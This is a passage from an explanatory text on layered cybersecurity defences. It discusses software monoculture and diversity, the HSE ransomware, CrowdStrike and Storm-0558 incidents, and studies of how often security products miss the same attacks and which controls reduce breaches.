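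The HSE refused to pay the ransom of almost $20 million, but on May 20 the attackers published a decryption key anyway. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General, restoring from backups, which were mostly on disks and tapes, would have taken much longer. PwC thinks some data would likely have been lost for good. Even with the key, the HSE had decrypted only 47% of its servers after a month, and it needed 130 days to get 99% of its applications back.

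### Stolen data, too many alerts and the security budget

Defenders cannot take back data once it has been stolen. The HSE obtained a court order against sharing its files, but some of them had already appeared online. In August 2022 it still had not told the people whose data was stolen. Schwartau accepts that the time-based rule must treat secrecy separately from keeping systems running. A medical record stays sensitive for life, unlike a stolen password, which becomes worthless once its owner changes it.

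Containment can still reduce how much an intruder steals before the defenders respond. If one account can read 20 customer records a minute, an intruder using it can copy 1,500 in 75 minutes. A limit of one record a minute would reduce that to at most 75. The limit would annoy some employees, and it wouldn't protect the 75 customers whose records were copied.

Alert overload is a harder problem. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting service produces more than 14 million leads a day and sends its customers about 36,000 notifications a year, roughly one for every 142,000 leads. Software has to discard nearly all the leads, and some of those may be real attacks. Mandiant's advice to treat routine malware alerts as high priority follows from the 22-second hand-off, but a team with too many urgent alerts can't easily adopt it. Mandiant also recommends looking for connections between alerts instead of judging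 each one alone. That would have helped in Ireland, where the HSE never linked Beaumont's warning to its own antivirus alerts. Fewer alerts alone would probably not have helped, because the staff who read them didn't recognize the danger.

A firm might also take "assume breach" as a reason to spend less on prevention, and some advocates have encouraged this reading. iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers* reports that John Walton, a security manager at Microsoft, urged organizations to adopt an assume-breach mentality "over" a prevent-breach one. A commentary from the RSA Conference, a large security event, argues that detection should be at least as robust as protection.

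Neither prevention nor faster response is the better investment in general. If the pump firm has 20 intrusions a year and responds too late to 10% of them, it suffers two serious losses. Halving either the number of intrusions or the share of late responses would reduce this to one, so the firm should start with whichever is cheaper to halve. Prevention also leaves analysts with fewer intrusions to handle. However, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that attackers now exploit a vulnerability an average of seven days before its patch appears, and prompt patching can't stop those attacks.

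The HSE could have made inexpensive improvements on both sides, such as updating its antivirus software and having someone qualified read the alerts. The attack cost it €51 million directly in 2021, not counting staff time or the costs of the independently run hospitals. It first estimated that better security would cost almost €657 million over seven years.

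## Shared software and the case for diversity

A firm that segments its network and catches intruders quickly can still lose most of its machines in one morning if they all run the same flawed software. A monoculture is a group of systems that run the same software and so share its flaws. It undermines premise B, that layers miss different attacks, at the level of whole systems.

### The 2003 argument against monoculture

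Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, made the best-known case against monoculture, with Microsoft Windows as the example. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Society depends on networked computers, and nearly all those on people's desks run one operating system. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.
2. Machines with the same operating system have the same vulnerabilities.
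3. An attacker with an exploit for one machine can reuse it on the others without having to guess much about them. The worms Nimda and Slammer spread quickly for this reason.
4. The damage is therefore correlated. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns, but they don't help against an attack that can reach them all.
5. Patching can't solve the problem, because few users keep up. By mid-September 2003 Microsoft had issued 39 patches that year, and Slammer had exploited a flaw whose patch was six months old.
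6. Only a mixture of different systems limits the damage.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a government or a critical industry. It also called for Microsoft to publish its interfaces and support Office on competing systems.

Steps 2 to 4 are hard to dispute, but step 6 is weaker. Nimda, their own example, could spread through any of five vulnerabilities, and an attacker could similarly bundle an exploit for Windows with one for its main competitor. A 50% cap would also do little to slow a fast worm. If a worm picks addresses at random, halving the number of vulnerable machines halves its early growth rate, so a worm that doubled every ten seconds would double every twenty, which is still much too fast for anyone to respond by hand.

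A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust proceedings published the paper, but said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer lost his job at the consulting company @Stake after the paper appeared.

### The case for standardizing

In 2007 the US Air Force planned to give all its new desktop computers virtually the same software. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University held a workshop on whether this was wise. In the resulting report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, the answer depends on the kind of attack:

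- Configuration attacks exploit a setting that an administrator or user got wrong. A monoculture helps here, because experts can work out one secure configuration and copy it to every machine.
- Technology attacks exploit an error in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, for the reasons Geer and colleagues gave.
- Trust attacks exploit one machine's trust in another. Diversity makes these easier, because an attacker can choose whichever machine has a usable flaw and attack the others from there.

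The workshop report advised the Air Force to go ahead, to add automatic variation between copies of the same software, and to redesign its networks so that machines trusted their neighbors less. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) likewise concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defense.

This advice rests on the belief that configuration errors were the most common weakness, though the participants acknowledged that they had no data on this. They also predicted that attackers would turn to technology attacks once easier attacks stopped working. According to Verizon's breach data, exploited vulnerabilities have since become the most common way for attackers to get in. This fits the prediction but could have many other causes.

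Other critics concentrated on the practical problems with diversity. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) pointed out that a firm with two operating systems has to watch for vulnerabilities in both. Bruce Schneier had co-written *CyberInsecurity*, but his *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) listed several flaws in its argument. He argued that one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert administrators, and that two operating systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America. Bradner (2004) calculated that with ten unrelated operating systems, one flaw would endanger only about 10% of an organization's machines, but doubted that anyone could find more than three to choose from.

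### Different products and shuffled memory

Using products that different people wrote is called natural diversity. Artificial diversity comes from making automatic, random changes to copies of the same product, which avoids the problem of having few operating systems to choose from.

The most common kind of artificial diversity randomizes the layout of memory. Many exploits overflow a buffer and make the program jump to an address that holds code useful to the attacker. On identical machines that address is the same, so the attacker can work it out once on their own computer. Windows Vista added a feature that loads parts of the operating system at random addresses. An exploit that jumps to the old address lands in the wrong place, and the program usually crashes within a few instructions.

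Suppose there are 65,536 possible positions (16 random bits) and the attacker makes one guess per machine. Against the pump firm's 400 employees, with one laptop each, the chance of getting into at least one is about 0.6%. Against 100,000 machines it is 78%, although the attacker would expect to get into only one or two. On nearly all the others, the program would crash. Schneider's report warns that randomization turns break-ins into outages, which may not be much better for a military command system. The attacker can guess again if the crashed program restarts automatically, and doesn't need to guess if a flaw reveals the layout.

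| Problem | Different products | Randomized copies of one product |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for a memory error in one product | Doesn't work on the other products | Usually crashes the program |
| Flaw in a standard that every product follows | No protection | No protection |
| Wrong settings | More likely, since there is more to configure | No effect |
| Stolen password or key | No protection | No protection |
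| Faulty update from one maker | Doesn't affect other makers' products | No protection |

The second row is a problem for Geer and colleagues, who wanted strict common standards so that different systems could work together. Schneider's report calls such standards a monoculture too, because every product that follows a standard inherits its flaws.

Language models may make it cheaper to create different versions of a program. *PatchyBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, 2026) used several models to rewrite programs that keep a group of servers in agreement even if some of them fail or come under an attacker's control. Automatic checks accepted only code that passed the original's tests and produced different compiled code. The models rewrote up to 65% of a program in this way. In a trial on three functions with known flaws, the rewritten versions did not contain the flaws, although nobody had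 told the models about them.

But code can look different and still fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson found this with human programmers, and Vogel and colleagues leave open whether different models make different mistakes. (AI safeguards built on a shared base model raise the same doubt.)

### How many flaws operating systems share

In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) measured how much natural diversity operating systems provide. They took reports from the US National Vulnerability Database for 11 server operating systems between 1994 and 2011 and removed doubtful entries and duplicates, which left 2,270 vulnerabilities. They then counted how many affected both systems in each of the 55 possible pairs.

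They did this for three set-ups. One included every vulnerability, and another left out those in optional applications such as games and web browsers. The strictest also left out those an attacker couldn't exploit over a network.

| Pair (A and B) | Flaws in A | Flaws in B | Shared | Share of A's flaws also in B | Shared under the strictest set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 495 | 560 | 265 | 54% | 85 |
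| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 | 279 | 57 | 37% | 33 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 213 | 444 | 66 | 31% | 13 |
| Solaris and Windows 2003 | 426 | 560 | 8 | 1.9% | 1 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 153 | 213 | 2 | 1.3% | 0 |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 213 | 560 | 1 | 0.5% | 1 |

The two systems in each of the first three rows belong to the same family and share a good deal of code. Systems from different families had very few flaws in common. Under the strictest set-up, about a third of all pairs shared no flaws, and only seven flaws affected four or more systems.

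Garcia and colleagues also checked whether past data could help in choosing systems. They selected the four systems whose reported flaws from 2000 to 2009 overlapped least: OpenBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows 2003. In 2010 and 2011, two new flaws each affected more than one of the four. When they repeated the selection under the strictest set-up, NetBSD replaced OpenBSD, and the new set had no shared flaws in those two years.

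These numbers support Geer and colleagues on overlap, but not their estimate that Windows would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. They made that estimate because Windows had four to six times as much code, and they assumed that complexity grows with the square of code size. Windows 2003 has 560 reported flaws, compared with 444 for Red Hat and 153 for OpenBSD. Reported flaws aren't the same as actual flaws, but researchers probably searched Windows harder, which would raise its count relative to the others.

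The low overlap also makes diversity more work. Over the 18 years, a firm that ran only Debian had 213 flaws to deal with. Adding OpenBSD raised the total to 364, because the two systems had only two flaws in common. RedMonk's objection is therefore strongest for the pairs that offer the most diversity.

Garcia and colleagues discuss several weaknesses in the data. When a report lists two systems, someone may have tested both or only suspected that both had the flaw, and a system may be missing from the list because nobody checked it. The database doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in practice. It may also list a flaw in a shared component under the component's name, in which case the study would have missed it.

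### Shared components

That last weakness matters because products from different makers often contain the same parts. The most widespread flaw in the study affected how six of the eleven systems handled TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. Another affected five systems through BIND, a widely used program that looks up internet addresses.

Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs, is a more serious example. In December 2021 its developers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The attacker might only need to type that line into a login form. Thousands of products contained the library, and many firms had no list of which ones. A firm could have bought its order system, web server and security software from three different makers and found Log4j in all three.

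A shared component can also carry a deliberate attack. In 2020 intruders hid a backdoor in an update to Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds. The update carried the company's genuine digital signature, and about 18,000 customers received it. Prompt updating had protected the finance company from the Dridex emails, but in this case it installed the backdoor.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

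Security software is a shared component too. CrowdStrike's Falcon is EDR software that runs deep inside the operating system to observe everything else. On July 19, 2024, the company sent Windows machines an update to help Falcon recognize new attacks. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that Falcon expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21. The mismatch led Falcon to try to read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed Windows.

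Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. According to Insurance Journal (2024), it grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and interrupted health care and banking. Many machines crashed again each time they started, so technicians had to repair them one by one. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the update.

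The Falcon crash was a clear failure of premise E, that a new layer adds no weakness of its own, even though there was no attack and CrowdStrike says an attacker could not have exploited the bug. Firms had installed Falcon on their most important machines because those machines most needed protection, so the crash disabled them at the same time.

Natural diversity helped in this case. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that machines running Linux or macOS were unaffected. Windows machines with another company's EDR were also unaffected. The harm was itself a crash, so randomized memory could not have helped, since at best it turns an attack into a crash.

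The 50% cap that Geer and colleagues proposed would not have addressed this risk. The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows machines, and Microsoft attributed the scale of the disruption to the kind of enterprise that uses CrowdStrike. Market share is a poor measure of a monoculture if the few machines that share a product run airports and hospitals. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* observes that no specific measurement or threshold for monoculture exists, which leads to inconsistency and debate.

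A cheaper form of diversity is to update machines in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of its customers' machines and waited an hour, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases for these updates. The drawback is that the last machines to be updated wait longer for protection against new attacks, some of which take only minutes.

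### Storm-0558 and one signing key

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, linked the group to China and reported in 2024 that the hackers had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

When a user logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity server issues a token and signs it with a secret key. The mail server then accepts any token with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for government and business accounts, but it did because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens. The group could therefore forge tokens for other people's mailboxes without a password or a second factor.

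The Board could not establish how the group got the key. It found that Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023.

None of the victims could have prevented this by choosing different laptops, operating systems or EDR, because the attack never touched their machines. Each token stolen from Drift opened only one customer's account, but Storm-0558 had a signing key and could make new tokens for any customer it chose. The weakness was in the identity provider, on which zero trust depends.

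The way the intrusion was discovered better supports the case for diversity. The State Department noticed it in June because its analysts had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert depended on detailed logs, which Microsoft then included only in its more expensive licenses. When the department reported what it had seen, Microsoft investigated and found the other victims. Only one defender needs to detect an attack. If 22 organizations watch the same service in different ways, one may notice an attack that the other 21 miss.

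Centralization also made the repair easier. Microsoft could invalidate the forged tokens for every customer by revoking one key, whereas the makers of thousands of products that used Log4j each had to patch their own.

### Attackers who need one system and attackers who need them all

Whether diversity helps depends on how many systems the attacker has to break into. Suppose a firm has four servers. In any month, there is a 10% chance that an attacker has a working exploit for a given operating system, and the chances for different operating systems are independent. The last column assumes that the firm's staff maintain four operating systems less well than one, which raises the chance for each to 15%.

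| Servers the attacker needs | Four identical servers | Four different servers | Four different servers, less well maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 34% | 48% |
| At least two | 10% | 5% | 11% |
| All four | 10% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The average number of servers lost is the same in the first two columns, 0.4 a month. Diversity by itself only replaces rare, large losses with frequent, small ones. That is better for a hospital that can keep working with three of its four servers. But if each server holds a full copy of the patient records, a thief needs to break into only one, so diversity more than triples the risk that the records will be stolen.

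The middle row applies to the systems that Garcia and colleagues and Vogel and colleagues had in mind, in which four servers vote and can outvote one compromised member. Diversity halves the risk in these systems if maintenance stays equally good. With the poorer maintenance in the last column, four different servers are slightly riskier than four identical ones, which illustrates Schneier's objection.

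Layers that an attacker must pass one after another belong in the bottom row, so they should differ as much as a firm can manage. Machines that sit side by side and trust one another belong in the top row, where it is safer for all of them to run the same well-maintained system. Segmenting the network can move these machines out of the top row.

The pump firm should therefore run the same operating system on all its laptops and have one competent team look after it. But it should keep its backups on a different operating system, with security software from another maker, because an attacker who wants a ransom has to destroy both the order system and the backups.

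## Whether different security products miss the same attacks

A security product from a second maker helps only if it catches attacks that the first maker's product misses. To check this, a tester has to run the same attacks against both products and record which attacks get past each one. A few groups did this with attacks collected between 2008 and about 2014.

### Pairs of firewalls

The largest comparison, Frei's *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (2013), uses NSS Labs' tests of 37 security products from 24 makers. NSS engineers ran working exploits for known flaws against each product and recorded which ones it blocked. For 606 pairs of products, Frei compared the share of exploits that both missed with the share expected if they failed independently, which is their individual miss rates multiplied together.

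The table shows some of the averages. Endpoint products, such as antivirus software, run on the computer itself. The other two kinds inspect network traffic. Intrusion prevention systems block traffic that looks like an attack, and next-generation firewalls combine this inspection with ordinary firewall rules.

| Pair of products | Average miss rate of one product | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate |
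|---|---|---|---|
| Two endpoint products, 2012 | 45.4% | 20.5% | 26.0% |
| Two intrusion prevention systems, 2012 | 5.6% | 0.29% | 0.77% |
| Two firewalls, 2012 | 8.9% | 0.74% | 1.06% |
| Two firewalls, 2013 | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% |
| One intrusion prevention system and one firewall, 2012 | 5.6% and 8.9% | 0.50% | 1.07% |

For 91% of the 606 pairs of products, multiplying the two products' individual miss rates underestimated how often both would miss the same exploit. Among those pairs, the measured rate was on average 6.1 times the predicted one, and in the worst case 87 times. Only 19 pairs blocked every exploit.

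In the 2013 firewall test, the nine firewalls missed an average of 68 of the 1,711 exploits each. If their misses had been independent, two firewalls would on average have missed two or three of the same exploits. The average pair had 15 misses in common, and much of the excess came from eight exploits that got past all nine firewalls. Frei's counts of how many firewalls each exploit got past also let us calculate how many exploits would have got past larger stacks.

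| Firewalls in the stack | Exploits that all would miss if independent | Exploits that all missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 68 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| 4 | Less than 0.01 | 8.5 |
| 9 | Practically 0 | 8 |

The second firewall stops most of what the first one misses, and the third stops about a third of the rest. Adding more firewalls after that stops almost no further attacks. The eight exploits are a real example of the blind spot in the arithmetic for premise B (that layers miss different attacks), but they make up 0.47% of the test set, less than the 1% assumed there. They worked against widely used software, including a web browser and a popular file-transfer server, and an attacker could have used them without knowing which of these firewalls a victim had.

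On a scale from independence (0%) to complete overlap (100%), the endpoint pairs are at about 22% and the 2013 firewalls at 19%, so the two groups overlap by similar amounts. The measured rate of joint misses was only 1.3 times the predicted rate for the endpoint products, compared with 5.8 times for the firewalls, but this ratio can't be large when miss rates are high. Even two identical endpoint products would miss 45.4% together, which is only 2.2 times the prediction.

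Some of the overlap may come from pairing products from the same maker. Only ten makers supplied the 16 intrusion prevention systems, and four of the systems missed exactly 17 exploits each. This matters less for the 2013 firewalls, where eight makers supplied nine products.

The rates also don't predict how many real attacks would get through, because the test counted each exploit once, however often attackers used it. NSS Labs' *Modeling Exploit Evasions in Layered Security* (2012) reports that only 18% of the exploits in its tests were available in Metasploit, a common attack toolkit, or in popular crimeware kits. But NSS used no exploits for unknown flaws, and those would probably be harder for any product to recognize.

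### Antivirus engines

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012), in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, got a more favorable result for antivirus engines. In 2008 they collected 1,599 malware samples from decoy machines. They sent each sample daily for up to 30 days to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines. They excluded the six of 32 engines that missed more than 10% of submissions, so that very poor products would not exaggerate the benefit of adding others.

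None of the remaining 26 engines detected every sample on every day, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs (25%) did, as did 52% of the trios and every possible group of 15.

Part of this gain came from including a good engine. The best one missed only about 0.03% of submissions, so its partner had little left to catch. The researchers' simulations suggested that how fast larger groups improved depended more on differences in quality between engines than on the overlap between them.

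The result also depends on accepting an alarm from any one engine. Under that rule, 1,353 of the 2,600 trios caught everything. Only 119 did when two of the three engines had to agree. A firm might require agreement to reduce false alarms, but the samples were all malware, so the data can't show how many false alarms the stricter rule would prevent.

Bishop and colleagues tested only the part of each product that recognizes malware by its signature, a known pattern in the file. A complete product might have stopped some of the missed samples by detecting their behavior when they ran.

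### One attack seen by several kinds of product

Firms more often combine different kinds of security product than run several antivirus engines. In *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, Boggs, Du and Stolfo tested such combinations against attacks in which a web page installs malware on a visitor's computer. They used deliberately vulnerable virtual machines to follow links from a feed of a million spam emails a day. Whenever a page infected a machine, they stored the email, the web addresses, the network traffic and the malware file together. This let them test a spam filter on the email and an antivirus product on the file from the same attack.

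The researchers recorded 1,463 infections in five and a half weeks. Many came from nearly identical emails, so they sorted the infections into 36 groups and gave a product credit for a group only if it detected every attack in it.

The best antivirus product missed 7 of the 36 groups (19.4%), and the best list of malicious websites missed 14 (38.9%). If their misses were independent, both products would be expected to miss the same 7.6% of groups, or 2.7 groups. They both missed three, the closest whole number to that prediction. Across all pairs of products, the overlap in misses was on average only slightly greater than chance, and some pairs overlapped less than independent products would. Most of the products were antivirus engines, so the low overlap can't be entirely due to pairing different kinds of product.

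Boggs and colleagues also treated people as a layer. They sent a harmless copy of one email from each group to ten users. Of the 360 recipients, 17 clicked, and 23 of the 36 groups received no clicks. Chance could explain those 23 groups, because if every recipient had the same 5% chance of clicking on any email, about 22 groups would receive no clicks. The result therefore doesn't show that people recognized those emails as attacks. At the observed rate of 17 in 360, an email sent to all 400 employees of the pump firm would get about 19 clicks.

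### Why products overlap

Frei attributes the overlap in missed attacks to most makers using the same threat intelligence and vulnerability research feeds. VirusTotal also shares the samples it receives with all the antivirus makers.

Sharing threat data makes each product better but can leave them all with the same gaps. Suppose two products each miss 30% of attacks, independently, so that together they miss 9%. Both makers then subscribe to a feed that covers 90% of attacks and stop doing their own research. Each product now misses only 10%, which makes a firm that owns one of them much safer. But both products miss the same attacks, so a firm that owns both now misses 10% instead of 9%.

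Some antivirus makers also license a detection engine from a competitor, so two brands may share most of their misses. Neither Bishop and colleagues nor Boggs and colleagues name the commercial products they tested, so readers can't tell how much of the overlap comes from shared engines.

Some attacks are also hard for every product to detect. On average, even the ten best engines missed the most difficult samples in the 2008 collection more than half the time. Malware that changes its own code with each infection, for example, is difficult for any product that looks for known patterns. Using products from separate suppliers with separate research doesn't remove this cause of shared misses.

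Boggs and colleagues suggest that the low overlap in their data may come from a lack of sharing between makers, which seems to contradict Frei. The age of the attacks might explain the difference, though nobody has tested this. Boggs and colleagues tested most products within hours of an infection. The average product detected 11.3 of the 36 groups on the first scan and 27.3 after some weeks of daily retests. Each maker may at first know only the attacks it found itself, and later learn about those the others found. NSS used exploits that were often years old, so the remaining misses may be attacks that no maker thought worth covering.

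### When the weaker product adds more

The arithmetic for premise B showed that a fairly unreliable layer can be the best one to add, and the antivirus data contain real cases. Bishop and colleagues repeatedly removed the worst remaining antivirus engine. This improved the average engine but sometimes made the average pair worse, because the removed engine had been catching samples that stronger ones missed.

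The website list in the spam experiment, for example, missed twice as many groups as the best antivirus product, but it caught four of the seven that the antivirus product missed. A second antivirus product with the same 19.4% miss rate would have added less if it had caught three or fewer of those seven. Malware authors can disguise a file without changing the address it comes from, so a list of bad addresses has a good chance of catching what a file scanner misses.

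Choosing products this way requires some care about false alarms, because a product that flagged every file would catch everything the others miss but make the computer unusable. None of these three comparisons measured how often the products blocked something harmless, so they show the benefit of adding a product but not how many false alarms it would add.

"Layered security performs well if you do the right combinations," Frei told eWEEK. But a buyer can't identify those combinations from each product's separate score.

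### Evidence more than a decade old

Since these tests, many firms have added EDR to products that mainly recognized known files and traffic. No one seems to have published comparable joint miss rates for products sold in 2025 and 2026. Recent figures tend to treat each layer separately. Özeren Hacıoğlu, writing for the security-testing company Picus, reports results from five kinds of simulated attack, each testing a different layer. In 2026 the controls blocked 50% of attempts to download known malware. If a second layer also missed half of the attempts, the two together could miss anywhere from none to half of them.

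A security team should therefore not use Frei's 5.8 or the other old ratios in a risk calculation today. The misses of EDR products may overlap less than those of older products because EDR uses more kinds of evidence, or overlap more because makers train their products on shared samples. The general finding that multiplying miss rates is usually too optimistic is more likely to hold, because makers still share information and some attacks are still hard for every product to detect. The benefit of a second product is harder to generalize, because in the NSS tests a second network product stopped about 86% of the exploits the first missed, but a second endpoint product stopped only 43%.

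All three comparisons also used attacks that did not adapt to the defenses. In *Control effectiveness*, Erola, Axon and colleagues (2021) instead used a capture-the-flag study, in which people try to break into a prepared system and can change tactics when a control stops them. The aim was to help organizations and insurers judge the risk that remains after a firm has installed its controls.

Expert opinion is not a good substitute for such tests. *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness* (Axon, Erola and colleagues, 2021) reports how 30 security professionals rated 20 standard controls. Most of the professionals considered every control effective or very effective, and they disagreed widely about which were the least effective.

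A firm can measure how often its products miss the same attacks by running one set of simulated attacks against each product separately and recording which ones get through. The test has to be large to detect a small overlap. If 0.47% of attacks pass every product, as in the 2013 firewall test, a random sample of 36 attacks has only about a 16% chance of including at least one of them.

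## Whether firms with more controls suffer fewer breaches

Simulated attacks show what a product blocks on the day of the test. Firms buy the product to suffer fewer breaches over the following years, but the number of breaches also depends on how well their staff run it and on who attacks them. Field studies address this more directly by counting breaches at firms that have a control and at firms that lack it.

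### Eighteen field studies

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 such studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities. It includes only studies of real systems facing real attackers, which excludes laboratory tests of whether antivirus software recognizes a file. The studies measured 128 variables in incompatible ways, so the review compares rankings within each study instead of averaging the effects.

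Attack surface was the strongest predictor of incidents. Part of a firm's attack surface comes with the size of its business. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and tens of security indicators together explained only another 3%. A firm can reduce the rest of its attack surface by closing unused network ports, removing services it doesn't need, and replacing weak default settings with secure ones.

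Patching speed came second. The insurer Coalition found that customers with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to file a claim. Running software that its maker no longer supported was more strongly associated with claims than anything else Coalition tested.

Woods and Seymour found little evidence for or against particular security products. They concluded that how a firm runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. They found this result more believable because the companies that supplied most of the data can't easily sell the practice of running controls well, and they compared the result to health-industry studies that recommend fresh air and exercise over expensive treatment.

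Both authors have had ties to an insurer, although the article declares no conflict of interest. Seymour was writing for Coalition's blog by 2025, and Coalition's claims report is one of the 18 studies. These ties seem unlikely to have raised patching's ranking. But industry reports often omit details of their methods, so readers cannot check much of the evidence.

The ranking also favors controls that researchers can measure from outside a firm. Internet scans can detect open ports and outdated servers, which are used to assess the top two entries. They can't show whether a firm has segmented its internal network, so segmentation may be more valuable than its absence from the ranking suggests.

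### The puzzle of multi-factor authentication

Meyer, Burt and colleagues studied business accounts at Microsoft, their employer, over five months of 2022 in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023). Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious logins by hand, and the researchers used the results to estimate compromises among all accounts. Attackers compromised an estimated 1.0071% of accounts without multifactor authentication and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%.

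Accounts with MFA may have had more careful administrators, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. A second sample partly addresses this problem. It contained 7,861 accounts with MFA whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks.

The effect looks far smaller across whole firms. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched firms' answers to a security questionnaire with insurance claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the insurance broker divided the share of firms without it that had an incident by the share of firms with it that did.

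| Control | How many times likelier an incident was without it | Share of firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening, with software that enforces secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managing administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% |
| Aiming to patch high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing tests of staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
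| Aiming to patch critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Opening email attachments in a sandbox before delivery | 1.56 | 75% |
| MFA for remote logins, administrators and critical data | 1.44 | Not given |

MFA was the weakest of the eleven controls that Marsh tested, according to Woods and Seymour.

Much of the gap may arise because Microsoft counted stolen accounts, while Marsh counted incidents of every kind, including those that began with a flaw in a server or a false invoice. MFA doesn't stop these, so premise A, that every attack must pass every layer, is false. If 31% of incidents begin with a stolen password and MFA prevents 99% of those, total incidents fall by about 31%, which gives Marsh's ratio of 1.44. Marsh doesn't report how its clients' incidents began, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that the two results are compatible.

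Woods and Seymour suggest that firms also lose some of the benefit by introducing MFA unevenly. Suppose the pump firm has 400 accounts, each account has the risk that Meyer and colleagues estimated over five months, and attackers succeed or fail on each account independently.

| Accounts without MFA | Chance that attackers compromise at least one account |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 40 | 35% |
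| 200 | 87% |
| All 400 | 98% |

Leaving out a tenth of the accounts raises the risk more than tenfold. Attackers who look for the unprotected accounts would do better still.

Incident data fit this explanation. The security company Sophos surveyed organizations hit by ransomware for *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). Among those breached through stolen credentials, 97% had MFA somewhere. *Nowhere, man* (2026), Sophos' review of 661 incidents its own teams handled, found MFA missing in 59% of them. Cloud accounts often had it, but VPNs, firewall management login pages, and older applications did not.

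The attackers may also differ, because Marsh works with large organizations, which could face intruders skilled enough to get around a second factor. Meyer and colleagues cite a Google study of consumer accounts in which MFA and other login checks stopped all automated attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. If large organizations do face more skilled intruders, the kind of MFA they use should matter, and a later Marsh study offers some support for this. Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan research finds cyber incident response planning reduces breach likelihood* reports that firms whose MFA resisted phishing were 9% less likely to suffer a breach than firms with other kinds.

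None of these explanations accounts for the oddest results in Marsh's first study. The ratio was 0.85 for requiring MFA on administrator accounts and 0.84 for requiring it on critical data, so firms with these protections had slightly more incidents than firms without them. Marsh treats a ratio below one as no discernible effect. These results could be due to chance, but a useful control can also look harmful if attackers prefer to target the firms that adopt it.

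### Large firms, careful firms and optimistic answers

In the *InsurSec Report 2026*, based on claims made to the American insurer At-Bay, firms in the highest revenue band claimed 6.7 times as often as those with revenues under $25 million. Larger firms have more employees, suppliers and exposed systems, and they can also afford more controls.

Suppose a control halves every firm's risk, and that large firms adopt it more often than small ones.

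| Firms | Incidents among firms with the control | Incidents among firms without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 large firms | 48 of 800 (6%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| 1,000 small firms | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All 2,000 firms | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |

In the bottom row, Marsh's method would give a ratio of 0.8, and the control would seem to make firms less safe. Comparing firms of similar size would remove the error. Marsh tested each control without adjusting for firm size or the firm's other controls.

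Good management biases the results in the other direction. A firm with a competent security team tends to have many controls, and the team's work makes each control look more effective than it is. Woods and Seymour cite a study in which 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help restore encrypted files, but firms that use it probably also maintain their backups.

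The same bias may explain much of the 5.58 for hardening. Only 4% of firms lacked this control. Marsh puts the overall incident rate at 9.6%, and if that figure covers the same firms, about 8% of the hardened firms had an incident, compared with 45% of the others. Software that enforces settings is basic to Windows administration, so a firm that answered no in 2021 probably had other serious security problems. Hardening removes real openings for attackers, and other studies also rank it highly, but installing such software probably wouldn't cut a neglected network's risk by a factor of 5.58.

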